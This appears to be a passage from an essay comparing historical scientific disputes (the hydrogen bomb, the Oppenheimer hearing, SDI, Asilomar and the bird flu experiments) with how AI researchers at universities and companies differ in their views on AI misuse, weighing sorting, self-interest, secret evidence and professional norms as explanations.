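The two directors agreed about using the bomb but handled dissent differently. Compton disagreed with Franck and undercut his report, yet he forwarded it within a day and ordered a secret ballot. Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating the petition. Thorpe (2006) argues in *Oppenheimer* that an ideal of value-neutral science, in which researchers leave the purposes of their work to others, made it easier for the state to mobilise scientists. That ideal would have been familiar in Chicago too, so it cannot fully explain the difference.

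Physicists' own preferences helped determine who worked at Los Alamos. According to Truthout, Isidor Rabi turned down a senior post there because he preferred to help defeat Germany through work on radar. Portside connects Franck's later position with regret over his part in Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War.

### The hydrogen bomb

The same scientists soon had to choose again, in different jobs and with the Soviet Union as the enemy. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 revived a proposal for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to make hydrogen fuse and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over from the Army, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an urgent programme to build one.

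All eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee who met in late October 1949 advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, who chaired the meeting, and five others wrote that the United States should never build one, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it, which left more room to reconsider if the Soviet Union refused. The committee also doubted the existing design, though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. It still supported atomic bombs, and recommended producing more material for them and developing smaller ones for the battlefield.

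Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. They argued mainly that the Soviet Union might already be working on one, and that it would be intolerable for Stalin to have it while America did not. They also argued that nobody could know what the weapon would do until scientists had tried to make it. Teller wrote in 1950 that it was not a scientist's job to decide whether the country should build the bomb or how it should use it, though he was lobbying hard for the country to build it.

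Both sides had reacted to the same Soviet test. The committee thought America's existing atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, while Teller's side feared falling behind. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen weapons since before 1949, so Teller's side was right about the competition. The United States never offered to renounce the weapon, so it remains unknown whether such an offer could have worked.

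Several people had changed sides since 1945:

| Scientist | Main workplace and view in 1945 | Main workplace and view in 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Los Alamos; for military use | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton; against the urgent programme |
| Fermi | Los Alamos; for military use | University of Chicago; against |
| Lawrence | Berkeley; for military use | Berkeley; for |
| Seaborg | Met Lab; for a demonstration first | Berkeley; leaned towards going ahead |

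Seaborg, a member of the advisory committee, missed the meeting. He wrote that he deplored the prospect of the weapon but could not conclude that the country should refrain from developing it.

This table fits some versions of a workplace effect. Oppenheimer and Fermi had left the weapons laboratory and now opposed a new weapon, while Seaborg had moved to Lawrence's laboratory and leaned the same way as Lawrence. But the scientists were also deciding about a nearly finished weapon during a war in 1945, and about a much larger weapon in peacetime in 1949. Fermi could support the first and oppose the second without changing his principles.

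The type of employer predicted little about who supported or opposed the bomb. Two of the eight opponents came from business, Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Hartley Rowe of the United Fruit Company. The best-known supporters were all university professors, though Teller was spending much of his time at Los Alamos. Fermi, an opponent, held a post at the University of Chicago, as did Teller. Lawrence and Alvarez, who were also supporters, had something to gain because they hoped to build the reactors that would make material for the bomb.

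In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and some opponents relented. Hans Bethe, who had publicly criticised the weapon, went back to Los Alamos to help build it. Oppenheimer later said the new design was so attractive technically that nobody could argue against trying it. Rotblat had heard much the same reason from people who stayed at Los Alamos in 1944. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. That year, Lawrence's side also got a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California.

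### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953, Oppenheimer was publicly questioning the arms race. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists carried, he wrote that it would be "small comfort" in ten years' time that the Soviet Union was four years behind. He said he could not write about the facts behind this view because they were secret. His influence therefore depended on his security clearance, without which he could not see the evidence or discuss it with officials.

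In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition eight years earlier and was now the commission's general manager, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

In April and May 1954, a three-man board heard testimony on whether to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance. Rabi, Bethe and Fermi supported him. Alvarez testified against him, and Teller said he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld that decision by four to one in June, citing defects of character and his associations rather than his advice on the hydrogen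 bomb.

Oppenheimer's advice very likely played some part in the case against him. The commission had cleared him in 1947, when officials already knew about most of his communist connections. The New York Review of Books notes that hostility towards him grew after the advisory committee opposed an urgent hydrogen bomb programme, and that the Air Force was among his opponents. But he had also admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and his arrogance had made him personal enemies, so the case is not a clear example of punishment for dissent.

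Not everyone who had given the same advice as Oppenheimer suffered for it. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee in 1952 and kept the post throughout the affair. Oppenheimer himself remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study, which did not need the government's permission to employ him. A physicist at a weapons laboratory would usually have lost his job if he lost his clearance, so he had more reason than a professor to be cautious after the case, even if he agreed with Oppenheimer.

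Despite fear of the authorities, hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a letter defending their former director. After Teller testified against him, many physicists, including old friends from the wartime laboratory, stopped speaking to Teller. Scientists therefore risked retaliation from colleagues for siding with the government, as well as from officials for opposing it.

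## Later splits over missile defence and dangerous biology

A scientist's type of employer was a poor predictor of support for the hydrogen bomb. Missile defence in the 1980s looked more like a split between sectors, because thousands of university scientists refused money from a programme that government weapons laboratories were helping to build. In two disputes over dangerous biology, nearly all the scientists on both sides worked for universities or public research bodies. These cases help show whether scientists divide by employer or by whether they do the kind of work in dispute.

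### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", followed. It explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. According to Physics Today's *SDI*, Congress gave the programme $1.6 billion for 1985 and $3.5 billion for 1987. The 1987 figure was about a third less than the administration wanted.

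Critics feared that the shield would let some missiles through and still make nuclear war more likely, because the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overcome it. Supporters were more afraid that the Soviet Union would win the arms race. As in 1945, the critics objected to their own government's plans.

Some of the people in the SDI dispute had also argued over the hydrogen bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate* describes a lunch at the Livermore weapons laboratory, whose staff hoped to win Hans Bethe's support for SDI. Edward Teller, the programme's best-known scientific supporter, angrily accused Bethe of opposing him first on the hydrogen bomb and now on defensive weapons, and Bethe did not reply.

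### The pledge to refuse SDI money

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started the boycott in May 1985 with a campaign against accepting SDI grants, as Physics Today reported that July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two.

In the version of the pledge that the American Physical Society has published, the signatories called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that anyone who took part would lend a university's name to a dubious programme just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. On this view, even harmless laser research did damage if SDI funded it.

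Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut said the signatories included 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today.

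Most signatories probably gave up little money. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the vast majority worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but particle theorists and astronomers did make up a good part of many physics departments. A colleague said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in early 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. So even a laser specialist who signed gave up perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a grant.

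But signing carried a less obvious risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was not keen to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. A physicist with a Navy grant for unrelated work might have worried that she would lose that grant too if she signed.

The 3,000 proposals also show that universities were far from united. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially those whose research on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams could be useful to the programme.

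Other academics disliked SDI but would not join a boycott, so a count of boycott signatures would have missed their opposition. Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues.

### What physicists as a whole thought

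The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, paid for a poll that avoided this problem. Interviewers telephoned 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory, and Physics Today published the main results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction? | 54% yes, 29% no |
| Should the United States deploy it? | 23% for, 62% against |
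| Should it test SDI systems? | 43% for, 49% against |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 77% for, 21% against |
| Could the Russians develop effective countermeasures? | 83% yes, 11% no |

Professors in the leading departments were apparently more hostile to SDI than physicists in general. About 57% of them signed the pledge, while only 54% of the random sample took the smaller step of telling an interviewer that SDI was a mistake. However, some professors may have signed because their colleagues had. The poll would have been a good way to compare employers, since the society's members also worked for companies and government laboratories, but the published results are not broken down by employer.

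The pollsters also found that opposition was strongest among physicists who said they knew the most about SDI. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and much of the research was secret.

In another poll, a Cornell survey of National Academy of Sciences members, 78% of respondents rated the chances of an effective missile defence within 25 years as poor or extremely poor. Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University doubted that the respondents knew enough to judge. He wondered how many had taken part in the research, Physics Today reported. Peter Stein, one of the physicists behind the survey, replied that people often ask distinguished scientists about projects they are not involved in.

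Seitz led the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, which formed in 1986 to support SDI. About 90 scientists joined, half of them physicists. Its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, but also John Wheeler and Hans Mark of the University of Texas, and its spokesman taught at New York University. The public campaign for SDI was therefore largely academic too. The committee's small membership is weak evidence of how many people agreed with it, because supporters had less reason to organise when the government was already doing what they wanted.

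In the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, a committee spokesman claimed that the vast majority of scientists were "either pro or neutral". The random poll contradicts this for physicists.

### Objections inside the laboratories

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories protested separately and made milder demands. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) instead wrote an open letter to Congress that only current or former staff of such laboratories could sign. They said making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. By October more than 2,000 people had signed.

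Comparing these signatures with the 6,500 on the university pledge does not show which sector was more worried, because the letter asked for less and nobody has said how many people were eligible to sign it. Most of the 14 scientists who launched the letter also came from places such as Bell Laboratories, IBM and Brookhaven, which did not design nuclear weapons. J. Carson Mark had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos but had retired in 1973.

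Opinion at Livermore was mixed. The physicist William Barletta, who directed its beam research, supported SDI but thought a defence could not succeed unless treaties limited the number of attacking missiles. His colleague Hugh DeWitt thought only drastic cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals could justify such a defence, and urged the government to consider a Soviet offer to ban weapons in space.

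Roy Woodruff's case was about honesty more than danger. He managed Livermore's work on the X-ray laser, a device that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams aimed at missiles. In December 1983, Teller wrote to the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff thought such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". He drafted corrections to both letters but never sent them, because the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he didn't.

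Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In a grievance that became public two years later, he said that staying would have lent his credibility to Teller's claims, and that Batzel had then demoted him to an entry-level job (Los Angeles Times, *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, 1987). The University of California, which ran Livermore for the government, agreed to find him a suitable position.

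Congress's auditors only partly supported Woodruff. In GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), they confirmed that nobody had sent the corrections, but found that he had made similar claims himself. He had wanted to tell the science adviser that test results were in "qualitative" agreement with predictions, not "quantitative" agreement as Teller had said. About two weeks later, he wrote in a memo that two of the three results were in "excellent quantitative agreement". He had also briefed Nitze in person for two hours. When the auditors asked Livermore scientists who knew the laser well whether Teller's statements were accurate, the scientists did not generally agree.

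The week after the audit appeared, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and warned weapons scientists not to air their disagreements in public. He said he would put his money on Teller, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff, who by then ran the laboratory's arms treaty verification work, had put his house up for sale in case he had to leave. A Livermore physicist who shared Woodruff's doubts would have had good reason to keep quiet.

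Contractors' staff took similar risks. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job*, Ruquist (1988) describes leaving a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme. He had worked on missile defence since 1966 and had once believed in it. He thought he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for this reason.

### David Parnas and the software

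David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was also a defence insider. He consulted for the US Navy, held secret clearances and had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years. In 1985 the SDI office appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a nine-member panel on the computing that a missile defence would need (New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985)). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his resignation.

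Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining how software differs from most other engineering. A bridge that safely carries lorries of 10 and 20 tonnes will carry one of 15 tonnes, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that correctly tracks 10 missiles and 20 missiles could still fail at 15 because of a mistake in a line of code that runs only in that case. A large program also has too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

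Programmers normally deal with this by testing software in realistic conditions and correcting it in use. Parnas argued that neither would be possible for SDI:

1. The programmers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like until the battle, and the enemy could change them that day.
2. An attack could knock out an unpredictable part of the network of computers, sensors and weapons.
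3. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test.
4. The war would be over before anyone could find and fix a mistake.
5. The program would be larger than any before it, and other teams would keep changing its parts.

He concluded that nobody could ever trust the system, so the United States would have to keep its nuclear missiles and the Soviet Union would have to keep building more. He also stressed that he did not object to weapons research in general.

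The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group (1986), disagreed. Its members came from industry, government and universities, and they concluded that the computing and software were within reach. SDI officials also complained that physicists wrongly thought the programme was meant to be a perfect defence. The dispute was mainly about what the defence was for. If it was meant to protect cities, a single undetected mistake could kill millions of people, but a shield that might fail could still be useful for making a Soviet general less sure that a first strike would work.

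Parnas lost a well-paid consultancy but kept his professorship, so he could resign more easily than Ruquist. The strength of his essays, however, does not depend on who employed him.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The following year Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumours. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were among the people best placed to do the experiments.

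In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Most were scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists. The lawyers warned the scientists that if they were not careful, others would regulate them (Michigan Public (2025)).

Some participants wanted no rules, while others wanted public participation and an explicit ban on biological weapons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The majority agreed to continue most experiments, with stronger barriers where the danger seemed greater, and to postpone the most dangerous ones. The barriers included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

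The Asilomar organisers kept weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already dealt with the subject, but that they also feared an alarmist overreaction. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, sent three scientists to the meeting while planning secret weapons work with the new technique. Asilomar is often a model for meetings about AI misuse, but its participants mainly discussed accidents.

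In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Only laboratories that took its money had to follow them, but many companies that did not take it said they would comply voluntarily. Bills to extend the rules to everyone failed in Congress, though some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed their own. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the Asilomar ideas were meant for academic research, and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later.

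The gap mattered less in 1976 than it would have a few years later. Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded, had only just started, and nearly everyone with the necessary skills still worked on public grants.

### The bird flu experiments

In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The natural virus rarely spread between people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both teams had NIH funding and wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for.

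That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board was worried about malicious use, as OpenAI was with GPT-2 about seven years later. Flu researchers agreed to pause the experiments in January 2012. In March the board reviewed revised papers and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. Both came out within a few months. Most of the board's voting members were academics, as were Kawaoka and Fouchier.

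The dispute resumed in 2014 after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at American government laboratories. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) warned that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week, and called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, organised the group of 18, most of them laboratory scientists and epidemiologists (CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*).

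Within weeks, a group called Scientists for Science replied that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, said the Cambridge statement was one of several reasons for speaking up (CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*). The two groups were closer than the press coverage suggested, since both wanted a conference modelled on Asilomar.

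People can agree about the facts and still see the danger differently. Suppose that each laboratory has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. A virologist who thinks about her own laboratory may find that risk acceptable. An epidemiologist who adds up the risk from ten laboratories over ten years gets about 1%, and a pandemic could kill millions.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of each proposal. Like the rules after Asilomar, the pause depended on control of public money.

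### Employers or kinds of work

| Dispute | Harm feared | Who employed each side | What each side stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Critics: a faster arms race and a shield that fails. Supporters: Soviet superiority | Critics: mainly universities, with some companies and government laboratories. Supporters: weapons laboratories, contractors and some universities | Critics: a chance of grants, or their jobs if they were insiders. Supporters: budgets and jobs | Congress funded less than requested, and the United States never built the shield Reagan described |
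| Recombinant DNA | Cautious side: accidental release of harmful organisms. Opponents of rules: loss of scientific freedom | Almost entirely universities and public institutes | Cautious side: time on their own experiments. Opponents of rules: control over their research | A short halt, then rules for publicly funded work |
| Bird flu | Critics: terrorism and laboratory escapes. Defenders: being unprepared for a natural pandemic | Almost entirely universities and public institutes | Critics: usually little of their own research. Defenders: grants and publications | Full publication in 2012, then a US funding pause from 2014 to 2017 |

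Only missile defence produced anything like a split between sectors, and there were exceptions. Seitz and Wheeler supported SDI and DeWitt opposed it, the opposite of what their employers would have suggested.

Whether people did the disputed work themselves predicts their side somewhat better. At Cornell, the engineers who wanted SDI contracts and the physicists who refused them had the same employer but different specialisms. Fouchier and Kawaoka defended their own experiments, while their critic Lipsitch studied how diseases spread. But the Cambridge group also included laboratory scientists, and Ruquist turned against missile defence after working on it for two decades.

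The recombinant DNA case fits this explanation worst, because Boyer and Cohen asked for a halt to work that they could do better than almost anyone. The halt delayed them, but it delayed their rivals too, and none of them faced dismissal. By contrast, a Livermore physicist who wanted to halt the X-ray laser would have been trying to end his own project.

### The comparison with AI

In the missile defence dispute, as in the one over AI, outsiders could not see all the evidence. Seitz complained that critics had not taken part in the research, and some frontier-lab staff think much the same of professors who have never seen an unreleased model. But Woodruff and Teller had access to the same secret tests and still disagreed about what they meant. Two lab employees who see the same alarming result may likewise disagree about whether it proves a dangerous ability or is a promising concept that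 needs years of work.

A boycott would work differently in AI. SDI had one customer, the US government, and critics hoped that a shortage of respected scientists would persuade Congress to cut the program's budget. Frontier labs have private investors and millions of customers. If every professor in the top 20 computer science departments refused the labs' money, the labs would lose some research partners and perhaps some recruits, but could still train their next models. The professors might lose access to computing power that their universities can't afford.

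The biggest difference between AI and biology at the time of Asilomar is that companies lead AI. NIH could impose the Asilomar rules because biologists needed its grants. Attaching similar rules to public AI grants would bind university groups but leave out most of the strongest models. Governments can set rules for those models through laws such as California's SB 53, or through the contracts they sign as customers.

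The 1974 halt also came before there was an industry that could lose money from it. A frontier lab that paused alone would risk losing customers to rivals, and its staff hold shares whose value depends on those customers.

Withholding a dangerous result means something different in AI than in biology. A terrorist with the full bird flu papers would still have needed a laboratory, live virus and years of training to repeat the experiments, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only a suitable computer to run it.

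## Why views differ between employers

In the disputes over missile defence and bird flu, scientists tended to defend the kind of work they did themselves, either because their views had led them to it or because doing it had shaped their views. AI researchers' views could differ by employer for the same two reasons. One is sorting, where people with certain views choose certain employers or employers choose them. The other is a workplace effect, where the job changes what someone thinks.

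If sorting explains the difference, future company researchers and future professors would already hold different views before starting work. Under a workplace effect, their views would start out alike and diverge over time, and the views of someone who later changed sector would shift again.

### How much sorting could explain

The widest published gap is in Pew's survey, where 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly. Converting these percentages to odds (the number of people who hold a view divided by the number who don't) helps show how much sorting it would take to produce this gap.

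- University experts: 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50
- Company experts: 0.39 ÷ 0.61 = 0.64
- Odds ratio: 1.50 ÷ 0.64 = 2.3

An odds ratio is the same in both directions. If university experts have 2.3 times the odds of being distrustful, then trusting experts have 2.3 times the odds of working at a company. According to McClain and colleagues, 66% of their 1,013 experts worked at universities and 21% at companies, or about 669 and 213 people. That gives roughly these numbers:

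| Confidence in companies | At a university | At a company | Odds of working at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 401 | 83 | 0.21 |
| Everyone else | 268 | 130 | 0.49 |

The distrustful experts' odds of working at a company were 0.43 times everyone else's (1 divided by 2.3). Of the distrustful people in these two sectors, 17% worked at companies, compared with 33% of the rest. Sorting alone would produce the whole gap, without anyone changing their mind at work, if distrust kept about 16 in every 100 distrustful people out of company jobs they would otherwise have taken.

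A workplace effect could also explain the difference by itself. If 60% of new company recruits were distrustful, about a third of those distrustful recruits would have to lose their distrust on the job to bring the figure down to 39%. Neither number is far-fetched, and a single survey is consistent with either explanation or any mixture of the two.

Students' views could help explain the difference, since 40% of Pew's experts were still studying and many had yet to choose a sector. If people choose employers that suit their existing views, students' views should fall between those of professors and company staff, because students include future members of both groups. If the difference arises only because working at a company changes people's views, students should resemble professors. Pew's published tables compare experts by gender, age and sector, but not students with professors.

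### How scientists choose jobs

Studies of other scientists suggest that they choose jobs according to what they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) looked at postdoctoral biologists with several job offers. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less pay on average.

Stern had to compare offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Comparing salaries across different scientists would therefore hide how much pay they give up to be able to publish. The result also held when Stern left out offers from universities.

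Some AI researchers may accept less pay to avoid an employer whose customers they distrust, much as biologists two decades ago accepted 25% less for jobs that let them publish. But publishing also helps a scientist's career, so the 25% doesn't measure ethical conviction. Those biologists also had no offers like the ones frontier labs now make.

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about how much they valued independence, publishing, recognition from peers and basic research. Students who preferred industry cared less about these things and more about salary and resources. These differences existed before the students had taken a job, as we would expect if people sort themselves into jobs that fit their values. The survey didn't cover their views on harm.

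Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports that the same two researchers later surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, once at the start of their studies and again three years later. Four in five began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those had lost it entirely by the time they neared graduation.

Sorting is hard to separate from workplace effects because earlier workplaces can shape the preferences that guide researchers' choice of employer. A student who wants to be a professor might spend three years in a university laboratory, come to dislike academic life and join a company. Her preferences when the company hires her look like a cause of her choice, but her time in the laboratory helped to form them.

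No published study seems to have asked AI researchers about misuse before and after a change of job. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), the closest in design, traced researchers' moves from universities into industry and found that those in industry published less but received twice as many citations on average. It measured careers and output rather than opinions. Even for output, its discussion leaves open what the researchers who moved would have done if they had stayed.

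### Self-interest and funding

A researcher whose salary and shares depend on an AI product has an incentive to believe that it does little harm, and she may believe this sincerely. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that many conflicts of interest are unconscious, and that people justify their actions afterwards. Psychologists call thinking that favours a convenient conclusion "motivated reasoning".

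The best evidence comes from medicine, where many studies test similar products for different funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

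Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-funded studies did better than others at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since the people who wrote the conclusions had seen the results.

Even in drug trials, sorting could explain part of the pattern, because companies pay to test drugs they expect to work. How involved the company is also seems to matter. Among the 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders.

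In AI and related technology, financial ties are better documented than their effect on researchers' conclusions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined 17 position papers on the ethics or social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author who had ever received money from a large technology company. The count includes old consulting jobs and does not show whether those ten papers were more favorable to the companies.

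In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) counted industry ties more carefully in a neighbouring field. They checked 295 papers on social media from leading journals for authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through jobs, funding or joint work. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of them from only 20%. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support.

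If AI is similar, the category "university researcher" includes many people who have no dealings with companies and a few who have worked with them for years. A survey that recorded only employers would count some recipients of company money in the comparison group, and so would understate any effect of that money.

Pew's other results give a rough test of self-interest as an explanation. Company experts were only somewhat more hopeful than university experts that AI would benefit the country over the next 20 years (63% against 55%), and about as likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (12% against 15%). The 21-point gap appeared on the question about companies. A general difference in temperament would not produce that pattern. Loyalty to one's own industry would, but the same pattern would appear if people who dislike companies chose to work at universities, or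 if the answers reflected real knowledge of how companies behave.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found that company researchers trusted Western technology companies slightly less than university researchers did, and objected more to building surveillance tools. This counts against a simple version of the self-interest explanation, in which a company salary reliably makes people think well of the industry.

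Academics have interests too. A professor who loses her best students to a frontier lab and can't afford the computers to compete with it may find it satisfying to believe that the lab is reckless.

A sharper test would look at whose product causes the harm. If self-interest shapes these views, staff at labs with closed models should worry most about criminals using open-weight models, and staff at companies that release weights should worry less about this. The published surveys don't separate these two groups.

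### Unreleased models and secret facts

Some people at frontier labs and in government know things that professors don't. If this explains the difference in views, the disagreement should shrink once both sides see the same evidence. Frontier-lab staff should also differ from researchers at other companies, who have no more access to this information than academics do.

Researchers outside AI companies are at a disadvantage in studying misuse. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology differs from most other global scientific problems because the industry that might face regulation also produces and controls the data. For example, a professor can't find out how many people asked a chatbot for help with a nerve agent unless the company tells her.

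In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, a former lab researcher gave a different reason for insiders' confidence. He recalled that people inside the labs could look back two years, and then another two, and remember objections from those times that had proved false. This confidence comes partly from memory, and an academic who had tried every public model since GPT-2 could have learned much the same lesson a few months later.

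Sharing evidence doesn't always settle a dispute, as Teller and Woodruff's disagreement over the X-ray laser showed. People with different employers may also see different evidence. A lab's security team sees criminals' requests but rarely learns whether anyone lost money. A university criminologist who interviews fraud victims learns about the losses but may not know which model wrote the messages. Pooling their evidence could raise or lower either one's estimate of misuse risk.

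### Professional norms

Universities reward publication and criticism. Companies expect staff to protect trade secrets, and staff at weapons laboratories can be prosecuted for revealing classified information. These norms probably influence views on what to do about misuse more than views on how likely it is. A professor and a weapons scientist might both put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 5%, but withholding a result may be routine for the scientist and a serious step for the professor.

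The 2019 survey gives this weak support at best, since university and company researchers did not differ significantly over how much to share.

Norms also affect what people admit to colleagues, and academics in the 2025 interviews described a culture of scepticism. But in survey answers, academics appear no more sceptical of catastrophe than company staff. In the AI Impacts survey, reported in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), both groups gave median estimates of 5% for the chance of human extinction from AI and for the chance that the long-run outcome of machines outperforming people at every task would be extremely bad.

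The interviews and the survey are only loosely comparable, because they covered different people and different dangers, and perhaps few of the survey's company respondents worked at frontier labs. Still, their results are what one would expect if the two sectors differed more in what people say aloud than in what they believe.

### Holding users responsible

Many engineers regard harm as the responsibility of whoever uses their software. Researchers often described their worries this way in the UCL survey, where O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of written answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Fewer respondents criticised the technology or the companies behind it.

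Yet two-thirds of the same respondents thought that the makers of AI should be accountable for its practical effects. These views are compatible, since a person can worry about criminals using AI and also think its maker should have stopped them.

A habit of blaming users for harm that others blame on the product could make company staff look more worried about misuse than they are. If a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for a dangerous diet, an engineer at the company might call it misuse because the user ignored a warning, while a professor might call it a badly designed product. Both expect the same harm, but only the engineer's answer counts as concern about misuse.

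Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the choice of topics when they sorted the social media papers into five groups. Company ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, which often tested how individuals respond to false headlines, and rare in research on how platforms behave. The team could not establish that money had redirected anyone's research, since companies may fund people who already study users.

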